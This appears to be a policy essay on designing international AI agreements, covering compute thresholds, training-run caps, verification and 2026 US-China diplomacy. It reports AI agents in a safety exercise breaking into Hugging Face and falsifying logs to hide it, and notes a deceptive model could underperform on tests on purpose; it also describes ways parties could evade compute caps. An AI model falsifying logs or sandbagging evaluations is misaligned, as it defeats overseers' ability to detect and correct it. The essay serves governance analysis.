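# Matching what an AI agreement regulates to the risk it targets

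## The aims of an AI agreement and the things it could regulate

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of commitments between states about how they, and the companies under their laws, build and use AI systems. As of early December 2026, no agreement in force limits the chips, computation or models behind advanced AI. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, and governments have begun to discuss something much weaker. Drafters have to decide early what an agreement's rules apply to, and older treaties show how much depends on that choice.

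An agreement's *regulated object* is the thing its obligations attach to, such as a ship, a chip or a company. Its *aim* is the harm or course of events it should prevent or slow. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not the number of cruisers, and the signatories went on competing in cruisers until a 1930 treaty capped those too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better-chosen regulated object. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for uranium and plutonium, and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other. AI has no obvious equivalent to these materials, but it has a long chain of inputs and products, and a rule could attach to any of them.

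### Four aims

An agreement might aim to slow a capability race, in which developers (the companies or state bodies that train and run the most advanced, or "frontier", models) release stronger systems sooner than they would without competition. For example, a company might find that its new model misleads testers, hear that a rival will launch in three weeks, and release the model without finding out why it misleads them. Each advance may also speed up the next. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, wrote in a letter in November 2026 that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

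Preventing misuse means stopping people from deliberately using AI to do harm. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced services offline at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The government is treating the attack as AI-enabled because of its speed and nature, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Investigators have not established who was responsible.

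An agreement may also aim to keep capability from countries that have not joined it, its *non-parties*. Suppose the members promise not to train models beyond a certain size. If a company from a non-party rents chips in a data centre in another country and trains a larger model there, it defeats the purpose of the members' restraint. The US government is already concerned about such rentals. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions on China, and the new measures cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

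One aim is to prevent loss of human control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. A smaller example, which people did manage to stop, came in July 2026, when nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise, and they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting recounted by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The danger is that more capable systems could do the same without anyone noticing the false logs in time. The AISI wrote in its letter that AI "could" outrun human oversight, though it remains highly uncertain about this. It was firmer about present safety techniques, writing that "there is no reliable evidence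 they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

Misuse and loss of control can cause the same damage, such as a hacked hospital, but only in misuse does a person intend it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly told VOA that possible AI incidents could be deliberate attacks, or accidents or unexpected behaviour during research. The difference matters to drafters because vetting customers may keep a model away from criminals, but it would not have applied to the Hugging Face agents, which were not customers.

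### The chain from chip factory to user

The supply chain for AI chips starts with the machines that make them. The most advanced of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and one Dutch company, ASML, has supplied the ones in commercial use. A few manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, use them to make the AI chips that Nvidia and other firms design.

An AI chip does very large numbers of simple calculations at once. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a whole job in total FLOP. Newcomers often confuse these two quantities, which share the same abbreviation.

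AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts add them up in *H100-equivalents*. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, has a peak speed of about 2x10^15 (two quadrillion) FLOP per second. A chip three times as fast counts as three H100-equivalents. The measure is handy but somewhat crude, because arithmetic speed is only part of what makes a chip useful. The H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under US licence, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and so counts as one H100-equivalent, but its larger and faster memory makes it clearly better for some work.

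Chips are of little use for frontier AI unless thousands of them are together in a data centre, with fast links that let them share one job. Such sites are hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling.

A data centre can do two kinds of work. *Training* produces or improves a model. The chips run text or other data through the model, compare its output with the desired output, and adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, to shrink the error slightly. They repeat this an enormous number of times. One such computation is a *training run*, and its total FLOP is its *training compute*. *Inference* is running an existing model, for example to answer a question. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service produces billions of answers. The same chips can do both kinds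 of work, and training can include inference. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts practice tasks, which is inference, and the chips adjust its weights according to its scores, which is training.

To get from chips to training compute, one more number is necessary. A chip in a real run spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from its neighbours, so it falls short of its peak. The conversion used from here on assumes that an H100 runs at half its peak, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second:

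training compute (FLOP) ≈ H100-equivalents x seconds x 10^15

One H100 running for a day does about 8.6x10^19 FLOP, so ten thousand of them do 10^25 FLOP in a little under twelve days. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators already presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The same ten thousand chips would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and a hundred thousand chips would take a little under twelve days.

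These results are accurate to within about a factor of two. The peak of 2x10^15 is for arithmetic on low-precision, 8-bit numbers. On the 16-bit numbers that developers have commonly used in training, the H100's peak is only about 10^15, so for those the conversion assumes perfect efficiency. This hardly matters for estimating how long a run takes, but a treaty with a numerical limit would have to specify the precision in its text, or the parties would argue about it later.

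A training run produces a file of weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Whoever has the file can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These are called *open-weight* models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Other developers keep the file on their own servers and sell *access*. Customers send questions through an app or a programming interface, and the developer can log the questions, refuse some of them and close accounts. The last stage is *use*, which is whatever people or other software do with the model, from summarising letters to choosing military targets.

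Developers and their researchers act at each of these steps. They order the chips, plan the runs, store the weights and decide who gets access. They also find better methods, which can let a later run produce an equally capable model with less computation. A government can impose duties on them directly, whatever hardware they use. The table lists what a party could count at each step and what kind of rule could apply there.

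| Regulated object | What a party could count | What a rule could forbid or require |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Machines sold, and the factories that hold them | Forbid sales to non-parties, or new factories beyond an agreed number |
| Chips | Chips made, sold or held, in H100-equivalents | Forbid holdings above a quota; require a register of owners |
| Facilities | Sites, megawatts, chips per site | Forbid large sites that do not admit inspectors |
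| Training runs | FLOP per run, runs per year | Forbid runs above a set total of FLOP |
| Model weights | Copies, and where developers store them | Forbid open release or export; require a level of security |
| Access | Customers, queries, blocked requests | Require identity checks; forbid some functions for unvetted users |
| Use | Deployments, incidents | Forbid particular uses, such as strikes that no human has approved |
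| Developers and researchers | Firms, staff, spending, projects | Require licences, audits and incident reports; forbid some lines of research |

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The diplomatic steps of autumn 2026 deal with what governments tell each other, how companies should behave, and how armed forces may use AI, which all fall in the last two rows of the table. None of them limits chips, training runs or models. The existing limits on chips between the two leading AI powers are US export controls, which Washington imposes and can relax on its own.

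"A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" has the broadest membership of these texts. Twenty-two political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched it at the United Nations in September, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They want companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and governments to set common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask the UN to consider a body, modeled on the IAEA, that could verify compliance and call states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, as The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out. The closest any of this comes to regulating models is a threshold that would trigger a meeting, which the signatories have so far only requested.

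Washington and Beijing made their own arrangement days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States. They agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both official texts, which nearly match, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what notice each side would owe the other.

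Even a hotline would depend on rules for AI developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what US-China relations allow. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet and a weak source here, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the launch of the dialogue by 11 November.

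On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement between a government and companies rather than between states. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The word "will" appears only where they promise to meet regularly about standards. On that reading, a company could ignore the four layers without breaking the accord.

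Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. At the White House the next day, Trump said "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". That is looser than the headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which suggests a settled text. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no announcement of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese foreign ministry's account names no specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

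Bessent was more definite about one point, telling the broadcaster CNBC that both leaders want humans involved in any military decision that AI makes and no major military operation launched without a human involved. Such a rule would regulate how AI is used. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* observes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

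At the same APEC summit, Trump declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which is an obstacle to a wider agreement. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham is still seeking one, and told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wants the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a compact on AI when its leaders meet in Manchester in November 2027. He listed four safeguards: human control, openness from developers about risks and incidents, assessment by independent experts, and public benefit. The AISI expects to publish draft technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, IBTimes UK reports. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, Burnham will need American and Chinese assent, and he will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and open private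 talks instead.

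## How to test whether an object fits an aim

Starting from the harm is safer than starting from a list of possible regulated objects, because a drafter with a list will be tempted to choose whichever object is easiest to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) have a domestic regulator first identify the risk, then determine which models could pose it, choose a metric that picks out those models, set a threshold on that metric, and only then decide what to require of the models above it. An international agreement needs the same order, with one additional step at the start.

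### The aim as a causal chain

One step in testing whether an object fits an aim is to write down who would act, what they would need, and what has to happen before the harm occurs. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) do this for misuse with the "Misuse Chain" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. Someone acquires the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, which causes harm by some route, and then others respond. Rules can apply at any of these points.

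Anderljung and Hazell discuss the design of new toxins as one case. Someone who wants to cause harm this way needs a model that can propose toxic molecules, the ingredients to make them, and a way to distribute the product. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly restrict chemicals and their precursors and do not cover information about toxicity. For this harm, a rule on AI may be only a supplement to a rule on chemicals.

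The next step is to find the point after which nobody can undo the damage or recall its cause. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* why this point often comes earlier than one would expect. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little compute, so authorities would struggle to find every computer running one. Open release spreads copies further, and thieves can take weights that a developer keeps private. If a model designs a pathogen, the design can circulate without the model. They conclude that rules on deployment alone cannot protect against the most severe risks, and that states need rules on development too. This seems right for harms that one copy can do, but the argument is weaker for harms like mass automated fraud, which needs many copies running at once and so stays visible for longer.

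Here is a rough chain for each of the four aims. A real draft would need several chains for most of them.

| Aim | Who acts | What they need | Step that is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a capability race | Rival developers and their governments | Chips, training runs, researchers | A rival finishes a stronger model and the others rush to match it |
| Prevent misuse | Criminals, terrorists, hostile states | A capable model, plus means outside AI such as chemicals | Copies of the weights leave the developer's control |
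| Keep capability from non-parties | Companies and governments outside the agreement | Chips they own or rent, or someone else's weights | The non-party holds the weights |
| Prevent loss of control | An AI system, after people decide to train and run it | Computers, network access, possibly its own weights | The system runs on computers that its operators cannot find or shut down |

### Five questions for each object

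With the chain written, put the same questions to every candidate object:

1. What share of the routes to the harm passes through it?
2. Does it come before the irreversible step?
3. Can another party count it and check it?
4. What lawful activity would a rule on it burden?
5. How long will it stay relevant as methods change?

Nobody can calculate exactly what share of the routes to a risk an object covers, but a drafter can list the routes (train a model, adapt an existing one, download one, steal one, buy access) and cross off those that the object touches. Every new frontier model needs a great deal of compute, which is the main reason so many proposals regulate compute, but some dangerous tools need much less. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein structures, generally take about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose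 models, and that data quality matters much more for them. Gaps in coverage also open a route. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a cheat can get round almost any rule meant to slow AI development by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors.

Training compute can be estimated earlier than most alternatives can be measured. Companies plan expensive runs carefully, so they can estimate the total FLOP before they start, but they can test a model's capabilities only during training or afterwards. The timing of detection matters too. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime that discovers a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

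Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four advantages for counting and checking. It is detectable, because large data centres are hard to hide. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and each chip has a known speed. And very few firms make it. They rate compute "high" on all four properties, and data, algorithms and skilled people no higher than "medium" on any. They rate trained models "high" only for the small number of producers, and "low" for detectability and quantifiability.

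These ratings are the authors' judgements of how easily a government could control an object, not evidence that controlling it would prevent a particular harm. The tools for control are also less developed than the ratings might suggest. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals rely on tools, such as meters built into chips, that do not yet meet the standard a government would need.

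Anderljung and Hazell call the burden on lawful activity the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", since a restriction may reduce good uses more than bad ones. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, for example, refused to draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat". Anderljung and Hazell accept restrictions on capabilities where the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and there is a targeted way to intervene. A high compute threshold limits that burden because it spares small firms and academics, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024, and of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million. But the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller organisations.

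In an agreement between states, the burden includes whatever the inspected party has to reveal. Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and easy to identify, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons inside a factory full of legitimate trade secrets. A cluster of AI chips is as conspicuous as a silo, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once, and an inspector who checks its training runs could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips.

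Every threshold becomes outdated. Better training methods, which save compute, are a reason to lower it. If experience shows that models just above the threshold are harmless, or if many small firms begin to cross it, that is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. This could work as a signal to look more closely, but it would be useless as a prohibition, because a party that broke it with a record training run would also raise it.

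The definition of the object can go out of date too. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the compute used in *pre-training*, the large initial run, and to ignore later adjustment of the model, which usually took around 1% as much. Since then, reinforcement learning has become a major part of how developers build their models. The EU's AI Act is less likely to go out of date in this way, because one of its recitals counts compute from all the steps that improve a model before its release. Daley regards training compute as defensible for now but "not a permanent proxy", partly because models can gain new abilities by using more compute when they answer.

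### From a goal to a rule someone can check

The questions work only on a specific rule, and treaty goals seldom start out specific. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, shows how to rewrite a goal as a rule on models, data and code. For example, if the goal is to stop advanced models from helping people build weapons of mass destruction, the rule could require developers to run specified tests on every model trained with large-scale compute, to measure how far it increases access to such weapons. If the tests revealed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and show by further tests that it had, before deploying the model widely.

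Other goals translate in similar ways:

- A halt to a dangerous model becomes a ban on two things that leave traces. Further development would create a stronger model with a suspect training history, and further deployment would create new output from the existing one.
- A duty to reduce risks in deployment becomes a rule on inputs and outputs, such as filtering out certain requests.
- A limit on military models could become a limit on training data, for instance data about weapons. Baker and colleagues warn that small models may often be enough for narrow military applications, and these would escape.

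Once a goal has been turned into checkable claims, most of the checking is the same whatever the goal. Inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a developer used, and run the agreed tests on them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a developer of verification tools, gives the example of a claim that the model running on a set of chips is the one that passed certain evaluations. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Chinese and American researchers, looks at how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims".

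Baker and colleagues limit their method to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. By the conversion used earlier, a thousand H100s running for 90 days do about 8x10^24 FLOP, so the method mostly covers work around 10^25 FLOP and above. They also note that a checkable rule, such as "model trained with fewer than X FLOP", may not capture an aim like preventing harmful capabilities, and they leave that problem open. A drafter should therefore ask the five questions again once the rule is written, because turning the aim into a rule may have left out some of the routes.

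### Trigger, ceiling or condition

An agreement can use the same object in three ways. If a threshold on the object is a *trigger*, a party that crosses it must report, test or admit inspectors, but may continue the activity. If the threshold is a *ceiling*, no party may cross it. If it is a *condition*, a party may cross it only after meeting some requirement, such as passing a safety test.

So far, compute thresholds have been used to trigger further requirements. Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and to share their safety test results. In the EU, providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks, though a provider may still show that its model poses no systemic risk. Other laws use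 thresholds in the same way. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

Heim and Koessler think compute is best used as an "initial filter". Training compute correlates with a model's *loss*, which is its error on the training task. Loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, so compute correlates only weakly with risk. They propose that the cruder the measure, the cheaper and less final the requirements attached to it should be. They allow an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few rich companies, such as one that would require the largest sellers of computing power to verify who their customers are.

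A condition depends mostly on the test of whether it has been met. Capability tests measure something closer to the risk than FLOP counts do, but it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and a developer (or a deceptive model) could underperform on purpose. A condition also needs a prohibition that applies until it is met. Lifland points out that if a company must pause its large training runs until safeguards are in place, somebody has to check that none of its data centres is running one. Checking a condition is therefore seldom easier than checking a ceiling.

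Some rules are hard to classify. Daley imagines an agreement in which China and the United States may conduct training runs above a set size only if they declare them in advance and let the other side monitor them. This is formally a condition, but any run can meet it, so it works more like a trigger. Daley calls it a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, and thinks it might suit two governments that want to avoid surprises and do not expect a small lead to last.

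### A 10^25 FLOP line against misuse

Suppose a group of states wants to stop criminals from using AI to break into hospital computer systems, and somebody proposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. For the harm to occur, a developer must first train a model with strong hacking skills. Criminals must then get the model through its release, sale or theft, and use it against a hospital. The escape of the weights is the step that nobody can reverse.

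The line works well as a trigger. The developer knows before the run starts that the run will cross 10^25, so it can notify the authorities, plan its tests and secure the weights in time. A false alarm means some extra paperwork and testing, which is tolerable for a company spending millions of dollars on the run, and the duties can lapse if the model turns out to be harmless. The line misses small models with dangerous skills, but other rules can still cover them.

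The same line would forbid too much if it were used as a ceiling. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already above it. Most of what people do with such models is lawful, and the ban would apply to a model regardless of how it did on hacking tests.

The ceiling also misses some models it should stop. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. A model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could then perform like an unimproved model trained with between 5x10^25 and 2x10^26 FLOP. They expect regulators to account for known improvements when setting a threshold, and suggest a margin of about a factor of ten for future ones. But a ceiling ten times lower would ban many more harmless models.

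Even a very low ceiling on training compute would leave the easiest route open, because a criminal can download a released model instead of training one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8x10^25 FLOP and published its weights in July 2024. A trigger could have required hacking tests before that release, but neither a trigger nor a ceiling can recall the copies now.

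## Slowing a race with caps on training runs

According to writers for Lawfare, a US site about national security law, the United States and China think the winner of the AI race might gain unassailable military dominance, and the loser could face annihilation in a war against it. The writers themselves think the race is misguided. Companies feel a milder version of the same pressure as they compete for customers and investors. A side that slows down alone gives up the prize and grows more afraid as its rival carries on.

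A cap on both sides' training runs addresses the fear of falling behind, because neither side has to launch early to stay level. But each side must believe that the other is complying, and for this reason Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which wants states to keep the option of halting advanced AI.) AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is optimistic about inspection, and compares hiding an unapproved run from inspectors inside laboratories and data centres to hiding a take-off from air-traffic control. The comparison seems plausible for sites the inspectors know about.

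*America First*, a commentary on recent calls to pace AI development, questions whether the restraint has to be mutual. It starts from the claim that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and considers whether the country could slow down alone. The answer depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying the leader. Under a shared cap, the leader gives up the use of its larger clusters but keeps the models it has already trained, while the follower can keep scaling up its training runs until it reaches the cap.

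### What a cap counts

A training compute cap forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them give numbers, with caps between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The examples below use a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

Pre-training is the easiest part to count. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, the chips do about two operations per weight to produce the model's output and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6x10^22 FLOP. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure.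 Under a 10^24 FLOP cap, a model with 100 billion weights could train on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, this exempts most training, which uses lower precision, so a party could use far more compute than the cap is meant to allow without violating it.

Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count, because the model's practice attempts look like ordinary use. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, producing those attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. A cap that counted only the weight adjustments would have missed about 80% of the run's compute.

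Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, creates another loophole if each run counts separately. A developer can stop at 9x10^23 FLOP, start a "new" run from the resulting weights, and repeat. The cap should therefore apply to the total training a set of weights has ever had. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related trick called "compute structuring", which means splitting a run between several cloud providers so that each part falls below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split bank deposits.

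But counting all of a model's training compute toward the cap doesn't work for models that were already over it when the treaty began. Their developers could either never train them again, even to fix a security flaw, or go on training them without limit under an exemption. So the agreement needs a separate, lower limit on later training. Of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, only the one by Scher and colleagues bans later training above a stated figure, 10^23 FLOP. That adds only 0.1% to the compute of a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, but it could still matter a lot. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate that early reasoning training raised scores on some science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

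A developer can also use *distillation*, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's training run, and they do the same for models trained on data that a larger model generated. A treaty can reasonably count the compute used to generate the data. Counting the compute that trained the larger model is not practical, since a developer may have bought the outputs as an ordinary customer, and the web is full of AI-written text anyway. A capped developer could use distillation to rebuild what others already have, but the damage is limited because, as Epoch AI notes, distillation makes an existing level of capability easier to reach without giving access to a higher one.

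### How fast a fixed cap loses force

If better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given capability by 3x a year, the same capability takes a third of the compute after one year and a ninth after two, so a fixed cap permits stronger models over time. For a run at a 10^24 cap after two years, the table shows how much compute it would have taken to reach the same capability with the methods available when the cap began. It also shows how far the cap would have to fall over those two years to hold capability constant, and how long a single H100 would take to reach the lower cap.

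| Gain per year | What 10^24 FLOP matches after two years | Cap that holds capability still | Time for one H100 to reach that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9x10^24 | 1.1x10^23 | 1,290 days |
| 6x | 3.6x10^25 | 2.8x10^22 | 320 days |
| 16x | 2.6x10^26 | 3.9x10^21 | 45 days |
| 60x | 3.6x10^27 | 2.8x10^20 | 3 days |

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If training efficiency improves 16x a year, a cap that looked severe when the parties signed it would, within two years, allow models about as strong as the best ones at the time of signing.

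The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered only pre-training, in models from 2012 to 2023. Its 95% interval, after a data update, runs from 1.5x to 64x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with similar estimates, which imply that the compute needed halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they don't all measure the same thing. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), infers a gain of about 3x from the falling price of running open models, which a cap on training doesn't regulate.

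The 6x figure comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. The researchers combined about 40 benchmarks into one capability score for around 200 models, then used statistics to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of better software. Their estimate of the link between compute and capability is weak because it uses only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series. A different calculation in the same project gave 20x.

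The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Among models from 2023 to 2025, it finds the least training compute used to reach each capability level by each date, and fits a line to the decline. The median across levels was 16x a year, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60x. The method is noisy, with results for single levels ranging from 2x to 30,000x. The author's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

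In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16x while the weighted average fell to 44x. The critic withdrew that objection but kept others that would make recent models look more efficient than they are. Developers may tune newer models to the tests, newer models often use more compute to answer, and the data mostly leave out compute spent after pre-training. Still, the critic's own forecast for one capability level was that the training compute needed to reach it would fall about 13x in a year.

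Epoch AI's review gives a best guess that training efficiency, including post-training, improves 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. I think 3x a year is too low for planning because it leaves out post-training gains. At 10x a year, after two years a developer under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP at the start.

All of these estimates cover a period when nobody restricted research and the frontier kept growing. Frontier training compute rose about 5x a year, and OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3x a year. Some of the measured efficiency gain may depend on that growth. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3x10^16. If many improvements help more at larger scale, a cap that stops scaling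 also stops part of the efficiency gain. But that experiment used tiny training runs, and gains from better data might continue under a cap much as before.

One answer is to lower the cap on a schedule. Miotti's draft has the parties review the threshold at least once a year, because dangerous AI is expected to need less and less compute. A schedule will probably not match the rate at which training methods actually improve. If the cap fell 3x a year while methods improved 16x a year, a run at the cap after two years could match a run of about 2.8x10^25 FLOP at the start. A cap that fell too fast would forbid more and more harmless work. A limit on measured ability would avoid guessing the rate of improvement, but it could take effect only later.

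A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. At 60x a year, a single chip could break the lowered cap in three days (last column of the table), and inspectors can't watch every chip. Barnett concludes that restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on AI research itself, perhaps enforced by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. That would be intrusive, and it would stop working if AI systems took over the research.

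### Running models for longer, and training in many places

A developer that cannot train a larger model can run its existing one for longer on each answer. The MIRI analysis gives an example from Alibaba, which released the small Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and trained it with about a tenth of the compute. When the newer model reasons at length before answering, it beats the older one, but it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens.

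Computation used to run a model, rather than train it, doesn't count towards a cap on training. This weakens the cap less when the extra computation is expensive. Barnett points out that if dangerous results take very heavy inference, it would probably happen in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing, not only whether they are training a model.

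A cap also depends on detecting runs that exceed it, which could be harder when a run is split up. Large companies are learning to train across several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a state that splits 100,000 H100s between 20 data centres to cheat. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a state could easily afford it. Cheating on a 10^24 FLOP cap takes far fewer chips. About 1,300 H100s, split among thirteen sites of 100 each, could do ten times the permitted computation in 90 days.

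Small groups are also training models over the ordinary internet, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as a separate problem for governance. The obstacle is bandwidth, because in the standard method machines share their results after every step. At typical home upload speeds, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years. Newer methods let each machine work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing, with only a small loss of quality when few sites take part. The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one to eight lowers quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

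As of December 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used between 6x10^22 and 6x10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the frontier. They were growing about 20x a year, against 5x at the frontier, and Epoch AI judged that they were unlikely to catch up this decade. Under a cap, however, the relevant comparison is with the cap rather than the frontier, and the largest of these runs were already close to 10^24 FLOP. Templar, the biggest active network Epoch AI found, was running at 9x10^17 FLOP per second, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days.

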